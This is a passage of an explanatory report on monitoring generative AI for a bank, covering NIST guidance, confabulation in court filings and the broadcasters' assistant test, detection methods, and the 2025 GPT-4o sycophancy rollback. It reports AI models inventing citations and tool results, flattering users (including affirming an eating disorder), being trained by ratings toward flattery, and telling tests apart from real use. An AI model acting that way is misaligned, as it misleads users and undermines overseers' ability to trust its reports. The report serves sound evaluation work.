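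MS-4.2-004 recommends documenting cases in which people or other systems override the AI's decisions. Lenders will find this recommendation the most familiar, since they already track how often employees overrule a credit score. The override rate is hard to interpret alone. If employees correct only 2% of the chatbot's drafts, the drafts may be good, or the employees may have stopped reading them. The bank could check by planting a few faulty drafts and counting how many go uncorrected. But the only analysis NIST suggests for overrides is to look for links to content provenance, and provenance will rarely be why an employee corrects a draft about a car loan. NIST's narrow suggestion probably reflects the topics its working group chose.

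This vagueness is defensible because NIST wrote for hospitals, game studios and banks at once, and a hospital could not accept an error rate that would be tolerable in a game. NIST also described the science of AI measurement as generally immature, so precise numbers might have given false confidence. Organisations can set their own thresholds, and NIST suggests that they document risks they cannot measure (MS-1.1-009).

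Still, NIST could have included worked examples without turning them into standards. It describes frequency with words such as "regularly" and "ongoing", which are less specific than the yearly review that US bank regulators expected until 2026. Even a yearly review is infrequent for a product that can change every week. NIST addressed the difficulties of monitoring more directly in AI 800-4.

### Are these failures really new?

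Parts of the profile support the view that generative AI is a continuation of earlier AI. In an appendix, NIST writes that organisations can use their existing AI governance tools on generative systems, and lists 25 examples, including monitoring, incident response, change controls and decommissioning. The actions in the 2023 framework still apply, and the profile adds to them. The OCC took a similar approach in its November framework for bank examiners, which covers credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service in one document.

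Yet NIST also notes in the appendix that people typically understand the risks and long-term performance of generative AI less well than those of other AI tools. It concludes that generative systems may need different levels of oversight, more human review and more documentation.

NIST's later work on incidents is just as mixed. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST bulletin about a May meeting of more than 400 people, calls the challenges of managing AI incidents unique. They include harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, as well as attacks on AI systems. But one of NIST's main planned tasks is to update its existing guidelines on cybersecurity incidents. It will also explore new resources for model developers. This division seems sensible because a bank, for example, already has people who respond to incidents, but they may not know what evidence to keep when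 a chatbot causes one.

The best argument for treating generative AI as distinct is that people can use it for almost anything. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, argue that new uses keep creating new risks, so a list of risks is always incomplete. They prefer to study failure modes, which are recurring patterns of breakdown that can cause different harms in different settings. The same failure, a false date, is a nuisance in a trivia quiz but could be expensive in a loan application. A bank could keep its monitoring manageable by looking for a dozen recurring failures instead of trying to foresee every use. The idea also gives some support to the continuity side, because several of the failure modes, such as poor-quality data, are as old as machine learning.

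Li and colleagues surveyed 960 people in the US to find out which failures the public knows about. Each participant considered a scenario involving a fictional chatbot called Waso, such as a user asking for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. People widely knew about failures visible in the output, such as hallucination, but often not about those that begin earlier, such as developers' problematic collection and use of data. A deployer that relies on complaints would probably miss these earlier failures too. This is an inference, because the survey measured awareness in imagined situations and not what users of a real product report.

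Generative systems can also make their errors persuasive, because a chatbot can give reasons for a wrong answer, while a wrong credit score is only a number. NIST warns that models sometimes invent the logic or citations that appear to support an answer, so a customer who looks for a source may be given one that does not exist. This is partly a difference of degree, since banks also trusted their numerical models too much before the 2008 financial crisis.

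Deliberate misuse distinguishes the two kinds of system more clearly. An applicant who games a credit score may get a loan she should not have, while someone who gets around a general chatbot's safeguards may get help harming people who have never used it. The chatbot's monitors therefore have to watch its users as well as its outputs, which raises privacy questions that hardly arise for a credit score. Bank fraud departments have long watched for criminals, so this task is new mainly to the people who validate models.

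### Confabulation and bias as test cases

NIST describes confabulation as a natural result of how generative models work. They produce output that approximates the statistical distribution of their training data, and this output may or may not be true. In that sense, confabulations are prediction errors, which credit models also make.

But the two kinds of error need different checks. A back-test measures a credit score's accuracy over thousands of borrowers, so one unexpected default does not make the score wrong. If the chatbot tells a borrower that the bank ignores missed payments after six months, and the bank has no such rule, that reply is false however good the other replies are.

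A bank's closest precedent for checking individual statements is its call centre, where supervisors listen to recorded calls to catch false statements by employees. The bank can check its chatbot the same way, but will need to do so on a larger scale, because a chatbot may repeat a mistake to anyone who asks a similar question, not only to the customers one employee speaks to. The check also depends on the product. NIST points out that people may want invented content from an image or video generator, so a tool that flagged every departure from fact would be useless there.

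On confabulation, then, the distinctness side is right about measurement, while the continuity side is right that the bank already has people and procedures it can adapt. Bias gives more support to continuity. Lenders already have ways to compare how a model treats different groups, and in MS-2.11-002 NIST recommends the standard measures for generative systems that lead to a category or a number. One is demographic parity, which requires equal rates of a favourable decision:

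P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

Another, equal opportunity, makes the same comparison only among people who deserve the favourable decision, such as borrowers who would repay:

P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

Suppose the chatbot decides which customers to refer to a mortgage adviser. If it refers 30% of one group and 20% of another, it fails demographic parity, and the bank can calculate this the same way it would for a score. Equal opportunity is harder to check because the bank has to know which customers should have been referred, and here too it lacks ground truth.

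Testing written advice takes an extra step. The bank can send the chatbot pairs of questions that differ only in the customer's name, then ask reviewers who cannot see the names whether each reply encourages the customer to apply. NIST suggests such counterfactual prompts, and economists used a similar method long before chatbots, sending employers matched job applications to detect discrimination. MS-2.11-002 also recommends sampling live traffic and labelling denigrating content by hand. This guidance is much more specific than anything in MG-4.1-002, probably because researchers had already spent years measuring bias in predictive models.

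Some kinds of bias are hard to measure with the old methods. NIST reports that image generators show too few women, people from racial minorities or people with disabilities when asked for pictures of doctors or judges. No one is applying for anything, so there are no approval rates to compare. The monitor must also choose a baseline, and people disagree about whether the pictures should match current judges or the population they serve. NIST acknowledges that the right baseline can be hard to establish when the harm is a difference between groups.

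Homogenization is even harder for one organisation to detect. If many banks build on the same foundation model, their chatbots may all favour the same kind of customer, but each bank will see only its own logs. Even this risk has a precedent, since NIST names lending among the areas where organisations that rely on one algorithm can fail together. Whether lenders share a credit score or a foundation model, someone would have to compare data from several of them to notice the problem.

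## False answers: court filings and the broadcasters' test of AI assistants

Confabulation is the only risk in NIST's profile that is entirely new to a team used to monitoring credit scores. Two large collections of evidence, in which people outside the AI companies found the errors, show what it looks like after release. Courts around the world have dealt with more than 2,000 cases in which someone relied on material that an AI system had invented, and in 2025 public broadcasters had journalists evaluate 2,709 answers from four AI assistants.

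### Why language models make things up

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict what comes next in a huge collection of documents. If a customer asks the bank's chatbot about a rule that its documents don't mention, a likely continuation is a sentence that sounds like a bank rule.

Some errors would follow even if every training document were true, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove. Their paper, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, compares writing text with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Take a pile that is half true statements from the training data and half random plausible falsehoods, and call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that almost never produced falsehoods would be good at this sorting. So if the sorting is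 hard, the model must produce falsehoods:

error rate ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − V ÷ E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible errors. For birthdays, V ÷ E is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies at that threshold. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

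Correct birthdays are hard to tell from wrong ones because birthdays follow no pattern. For facts like these, the proof implies that a freshly pretrained model's error rate will be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A bank's rule on missed payments is probably more like an obscure birthday than like the capital of France.

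Developers then train the model further to make it useful, and they could use this stage to teach it to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the industry's tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns none, so a model that always guesses gets a higher expected score.

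They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a mistake. With t at 0.9, a mistake loses nine points. Guessing would now average 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points for the model that is 60% sure, so it should abstain.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. One is a 2024 proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models without further training, because a system that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether declining to answer counts as a failure. A bank could build the fixed-database system, but it would be more like a searchable list of questions than a chatbot.

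The other explanation is human feedback. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters prefer confident ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the guessing argument to these ratings and to grading by models. If that is right, changing the benchmarks would help less than Kalai and colleagues hope, because training on ratings would still reward confident guesses.

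### Why ordinary alerts miss it

The usual software alerts miss confabulation. They detect error messages, servers that stop responding and replies that take too long, but a false answer, such as an invented fee waiver, triggers no error message and arrives as quickly as a true one.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, ran automatically generated conversations through a working AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded rule. In one run of 381 conversations, the check failed 121, and in all of them the agent had stopped responding. The check passed another 144 in which the agent did respond but a model grader flagged a problem with the quality of the conversation.

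### Invented citations in court

Court filings are one of the few places where someone other than the AI's user has both a reason to check its output and an easy way to do it. Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments. Anyone with access to case law can look up those decisions, and the opposing side benefits if one turns out to be fake.

*Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, made the problem famous. Two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for copies, they submitted opinions that ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025) he called that assumption naive.

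Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. To be included, a case needs a decision in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call. The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal data company that analysed the download. The database grew by about five cases a day between those dates.

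In the US, people representing themselves account for 885 entries in the database and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. More people now use the models and judges know what to look for, so the rise doesn't mean that the models got worse. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the database, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. The database also leaves out fake citations that no one noticed.

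The database is also a poor guide to which product failed. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 entries for US lawyers. About 57 of those named ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 named a product sold specifically to lawyers. A developer would usually be unable to tell whether its own model was responsible, let alone which version.

In *Fletcher v. Experian*, one of these cases, Robert Fletcher sued a lender and a credit reporting agency, saying that someone had stolen his identity and opened a car finance account in his name. The trial court found that his lawyer had barely investigated the claims and ordered the lawyer and his firm to pay about $33,000 of the other side's fees. The firm appealed. Another lawyer at the firm filed a reply brief around early September 2025, a date estimated in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1453*.

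On 18 December the appeals court ordered her to explain the brief. It had found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations, including a claim that an earlier decision had reversed a penalty when it had upheld one. She answered that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges did not find this credible and sent more questions. She then admitted using AI, but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs.

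The judges checked the case summaries on the free legal websites she named and found none of the false quotations. Two other sources on her list were generative AI products, but the court never established which tool had produced the errors. On 18 February 2026, the court fined her $2,500. The chief judge's opinion, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), concludes that she used AI to write most or all of the brief and checked none of it. Her firm had already won the appeal in January because the court decided that the original lawyer deserved a better chance to defend himself.

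Here the judges found the errors themselves. But in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the opposing party found the fabricated quotations in a filing by a US government lawyer. A provider would have trouble noticing either kind of case, because a lawyer asking for a draft looks like any other user and the provider never sees what she files.

A provider could still check citations before showing them to the user, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. But a checker now has to do more than confirm that a case exists. It would have to find each quoted passage and compare the words, because, as Elrod observes, the problem is now often false quotations from real cases. In Fletcher's brief, 15 of the 16 false quotations were attributed to real decisions and the other to the lender's brief.

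Connecting the model to a legal database doesn't solve the problem either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools with retrieval. Some people may also not realise that they are using generative AI. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a blog post, cites a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior British prosecutor had cited an imaginary case, apparently from an AI answer to an internet search. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a separate British tracker that had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases a week before the Guardian's report.

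### The broadcasters' test

Unlike Charlotin, the broadcasters could calculate an error rate, because they chose the questions themselves. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. (The EBU, or European Broadcasting Union, is an alliance of such broadcasters.)

The broadcasters put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each question included a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

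The 271 journalists who rated the answers did not know which assistant had written each one. They rated each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and any slant the assistant had added to the broadcaster's reporting. For each criterion, they chose between no issues, some issues and significant issues. An accuracy problem was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

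They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and an issue of some kind in 81%. The table gives the share of answers with a significant issue. All rows except the first come from the counts in the report's appendix.

| Type of issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
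| Factual accuracy | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Direct quotations, in answers that had any | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% | 12% |
| Missing context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The 45% can include answers that were entirely true but linked to no source, so it is not a hallucination rate. Gemini looks far worse than the others in the first row, yet it had the fewest significant factual errors. When the broadcasters combined facts and quotations, 20% of answers had a significant problem, and the four assistants' rates were within four percentage points of each other.

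Even that 20% includes errors that aren't confabulation in the strict sense. Weeks after Pope Francis died, several assistants said he was still Pope, and Copilot did so while also giving the date of his death. These answers were out of date, whereas Perplexity seems to have made up quotations from a trade union and a city council about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. A monitoring team would want to separate the two kinds of error, because fresher documents might correct the answers about the Pope but probably not the made-up quotations.

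The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (about 0.5%), including extra questions that some broadcasters added. In an earlier BBC test, the refusal rate was 3%. The low rate fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues that models learn to guess, though assistants that can search the web also have more information to draw on.

The broadcasters have a stake in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work and worry about losing readers. Hiding the assistants' names didn't remove that stake. But the questions were not designed to trip the assistants up, and project teams rechecked every significant issue that the journalists reported. The broadcasters describe no similar check on the answers that journalists passed, so the test may have missed more errors than it wrongly reported.

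In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant issues of any kind fell from 51% of 362 in December 2024 to 37% of 237 in the later test. That drop is too large to be chance if the answers are independent. The fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be chance. The BBC switched some assistants from paid to free versions between the tests, which makes the results less comparable.

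The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published a repeat in 2026. The test covered GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are far behind the models of late 2026, so its percentages are a poor guide to today's assistants. In a more recent but narrower study, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 85 separate problems in one batch of 160 conversations with the coffee-ordering agent, after the developers had fixed earlier faults. But those problems included lost orders and mishandled allergies as well as false statements.

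Journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. A bank with millions of conversations a year needs a faster method, at least for deciding which replies a person should read.

### Checking answers while people use the system

One approach compares the reply with the documents the system retrieved. Software splits the reply into separate claims and finds the most relevant passage for each. A smaller model then decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers call this natural language inference, and *HalluScan* (2026) notes that its success depends on how well the earlier steps split the reply and find the evidence. If the chatbot says the bank ignores missed payments after six months, but the lending policy sets the period at two years, the bank can block the reply or send it to an employee.

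Checking claims against the source documents finds those that the documents don't support, but it can miss false claims that the documents do support. Gemini presented a satirical radio sketch as news, and Copilot said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. A checker that compared the Oxford claim with that article might well have approved it. The bank has the same problem if an old eligibility page is still in its collection.

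Another approach needs no documents. The system answers the same question several times, and software measures how far the answers disagree. Different wording doesn't matter, only different meaning. This is the idea of semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, and the score is

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

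where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose the bank asks its chatbot ten times how long a missed payment counts. Five answers say six years, three say twelve months and two say it doesn't count at all. The score is about 1.03. If all ten agreed it would be 0, and if all ten differed it would be about 2.3. The three wrong birthdays from DeepSeek would score about 1.1, the maximum for three answers.

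A long reply can contain one false claim among nine true ones, so later versions test each claim separately. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a version that draws 25 replies to the same prompt and records whether each one supports the claim, contradicts it or is neutral. The claim's score is the entropy of the replies' distribution across those three groups. This takes 25 times as much computing as a single reply, so a bank would probably use it only on a sample or on risky topics.

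The test misses a wrong answer if the model gives it every time, because the entropy is then 0, just as it is for a right answer the model always gives. The score depends only on the model's own probabilities, so when the model assigns high probability to a wrong answer, drawing more samples repeats that answer.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They drew 15 extra answers to each of a set of trivia and science questions, and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer. They checked how often semantic entropy scored a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Across four fairly small open models, the rate was 82% to 92% for errors that varied and 36% to 54% for self-consistent errors. It can fall below 50% because right answers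 sometimes vary a little, whereas self-consistent errors by definition don't.

Larger models in the same families made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many self-consistent ones. If that pattern holds for much stronger models, which is uncertain, disagreement tests will catch a shrinking share of mistakes. The causes of confabulation suggest why. A model that never learned a birthday may guess a different date each time, but a model that read the same misconception on a thousand websites will probably repeat it. Repeated errors are also worse for a bank, because every customer who asks gets the same wrong answer.

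A second model can help, since different models tend to be consistently wrong about different things. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues gave the first model's answer to a second model and trained a small detector on the second model's internal activity. For one pair of models, this raised the detection figure for self-consistent errors from 83% to 87% without using the first model's internals. That would suit a bank whose supplier doesn't give it access to the model's internals, although the bank would need many answers already marked right or wrong by people to train the detector.

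Model graders are the most flexible option because they can apply any written standard. The automatic system that checked the coffee-ordering agent used one. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the system caught two of them. In another batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the system caught none.

Zhang and colleagues traced most of the grader's poor results to the software around it. The grader wrote a note about a suspected fault in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned the customer's basket or the step where the customer confirms the order. But the grader could score only whether the agent understood the request, kept to the brand's tone of voice, and personalised the reply. It filed 113 of the 114 under tone of voice. The check that could fail a conversation did not use the scores, so the notes had no effect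 even though the grader had detected many of the faults.

The grader was better at spotting a made-up statistic, which is visible in a single reply, than a mistake that depends on earlier messages. For example, one customer asked what was in the basket, then mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. Judging the agent's reply requires keeping track of what was in the basket.

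### Correcting for an imperfect grader

A grader misses some false replies and wrongly flags some true ones, so the share it flags is not the share that is false. The bank can correct for this if it knows two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of false replies that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of correct replies that it leaves alone. The flagged replies are then a mixture:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

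Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model graders. Suppose the grader flags 8% of the chatbot's replies, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated error rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75, or 4%. At that rate, 400 of every 10,000 replies are false, and the grader flags 320 of them. It also flags 480 of the 9,600 correct replies, so most of the replies it flags are correct. If the bank reported 8%, it would be reporting twice its real error rate.

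The bank has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from replies that people have checked by hand, and the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. The true rate would be 1.4% if specificity were 0.93 and 6.5% if it were 0.97. After checking 200 correct replies, the bank would know its specificity only to within about three points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to nearly 8%. If its reviewers instead read 200 random replies and counted the false ones, they would get 4%, give or take three points. The correction therefore doesn't replace reading a decent number of replies.

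The grader is more useful for detecting change. If the flagged rate rises from 8% to 11% next month, the estimate rises from 4% to 8%, and the increase would be about four points whether specificity is 0.93 or 0.97. This works only while the grader's accuracy stays the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states the same assumption for reusing one set of hand-checked answers across different models. When a supplier replaces the chatbot's model, the new one may make mistakes that the grader detects less reliably, so the bank should check a fresh sample by hand.

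The formula can also fail. If the grader flags fewer replies than its false alarms alone should produce, the estimate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to count how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points, set such estimates to zero. When sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the estimate becomes very unstable. In one batch, the automatic check on the coffee-ordering agent flagged nothing, so no formula could recover an error rate from its results.

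Even with a good estimate, the bank doesn't know which customers it misled. In the example, someone would have to read the 800 flagged replies to find the 320 false ones, and another 80 false replies would be among the 9,200 that the grader passed.

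## Sycophancy: the GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

Sycophancy is harder to catch than an invented bank rule. A reviewer can check the rule against the lending policy, but a sycophantic reply may contain no factual error. Suppose the customer with the missed payment tells the chatbot that she has decided to borrow more and buy a better car, and it congratulates her on knowing what she wants. No document contradicts that reply, and she may well give it a thumbs-up.

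In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. OpenAI published two accounts of the failure. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is brief and mostly blames too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on 2 May and explains how the company trains, tests and approves its updates. Willison (2025) found the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage. Outsiders can't check the test results OpenAI describes, but the second account is believable because it reflects poorly on the company.

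### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The developers decide how much each signal counts.

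The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

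The update then went through four kinds of check. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did a small A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a launch covered mostly harm by malicious users, rather than harm to users whom the model flatters. In the fourth check, experienced staff talked to the model before launch. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

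OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but this work had not produced a required pre-release test for sycophancy. The company therefore had to weigh good metrics against the unease of a few testers. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The decision to release the update despite the testers' objection was easier to defend at the time than it looks now, because the objection was vague and a company that held back every update that felt slightly off would release very few. OpenAI's earlier mistake seems worse to me. It knew about the risk of sycophancy but had no measurement that could have contradicted the ratings.

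The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT wrote "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". OpenAI later said that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

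Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The company had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle.

OpenAI withdrew the update quickly for a product with 500 million weekly users. But the update's sycophancy was obvious enough for people to notice within a weekend, and a subtler version might have stayed in use for months.

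### Why the ratings misled OpenAI

A toy calculation shows how changes that look harmless alone can tip a model into flattery. Suppose training scores each reply by its quality and by how much users approve of it:

score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

Here w is the weight on approval. A candid reply to the customer has a quality of 0.8 and an approval of 0.5. A flattering one has a quality of 0.4 and an approval of 0.9. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its weights.)

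| Weight on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.525 |
| 0.40 | 0.680 | 0.600 |
| 0.55 | 0.635 | 0.675 |

If the weight starts at 0.25 and two separate changes each add 0.15, either change alone leaves the candid reply ahead, so a team that tested them one at a time would see nothing wrong. With both changes, the flattering reply moves ahead and training favours it.

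The A/B test could not correct this, because it relied heavily on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then used thumbs-up ratings, among other measures, to judge the result. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says sycophantic models may "exploit quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable" without giving better answers. Ratings would rise whether a model did this or really improved, so a developer can't tell from the rise alone which has happened.

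Sycophancy differs from drift, in which the world changes and the model stays the same. In April 2025 the model changed, while users presumably asked much the same things as the week before, so a stability index on their questions would have shown no shift. Drift in a lender's model eventually shows up in its defaults, whereas sycophancy can improve the figures a company watches most closely. The usual remedy for drift is to refit the model to recent data, but retraining a sycophantic model on recent ratings will probably make it more sycophantic.

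OpenAI's first remedy was to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help people who enjoy a flattering answer but regret it the next day. It would do less for the bank customer, who may struggle with her repayments a year later without connecting the problem to the chatbot. It could make matters worse for someone who comes to depend on the model, since she may remain very satisfied for years.

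A bank could test for sycophancy without knowing the right answer, using paired questions like those for detecting bias. Both would state the same facts, but one would come from a customer keen on the loan and the other from a customer reluctant to take it. The replies can reasonably differ in tone, but if the chatbot tells the first customer that the loan is affordable and the second that it isn't, at least one of them has received bad advice. The share of pairs in which the advice changes is a crude measure of sycophancy that customer ratings can't influence, though it would miss a chatbot that told everyone to borrow.

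### What OpenAI promised, and what it has published since

In May 2025 OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It would also treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and hallucination, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It promised to give more weight to hand testing by staff, to let volunteers test some updates early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

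OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests published that August, contains the clearest evidence that the company followed up. OpenAI had a grader score responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations chosen because they might provoke flattery, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In a random sample of live responses from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

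The offline score fell by 64%, so the two measurements roughly agree, which is reassuring. But the card gives the live result only as a relative change. If 10% of GPT-4o's responses were sycophantic, about 3% of GPT-5's still were, which would be a very large number of responses at ChatGPT's scale. The card also doesn't state whether the grader used in training was used for the measurements. If it was, the model may partly have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that this grader recognises, a problem similar to the one with thumbs-up ratings.

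The card sets no score that would stop a release. OpenAI's later *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, has none among its safety tests, and neither does OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the models that ChatGPT users received in August. The last two report tests for emotional reliance, which OpenAI had added to its safety review by the time of GPT-5.1. Emotional reliance is related to sycophancy but distinct from it, since a model can agree with a bad business plan without making anyone dependent on it.

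OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes a message promoting the update, which lists sycophancy among the things that had improved. But OpenAI has published no threshold that would show customers whether a bad sycophancy score can still stop a release.

### Replaying old conversations through a new model

OpenAI has published much more about deployment simulation, a general method for predicting how a model will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

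The team takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off just after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and model graders count the known kinds. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast rate for that kind of misbehaviour. After release, the team runs the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast.

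Simulating deployment addresses two weaknesses of ordinary testing. It uses prompts that people really type, so testers don't have to guess which topics will matter, and the model is less likely to recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to classify conversations, labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated traffic and 5.4% of real traffic.

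OpenAI piloted the method before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. The full study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It covered only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it left out business accounts and conversations with attached files.

The typical forecast was fairly close. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. Where a rate changed by at least half between releases, Williams and colleagues predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories that allow a comparison with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts, they were right in 12 of 13 such cases and the usual tests were right in 7.

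For GPT-5.4 the results were more mixed. The table shows some of the forecasts, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
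| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
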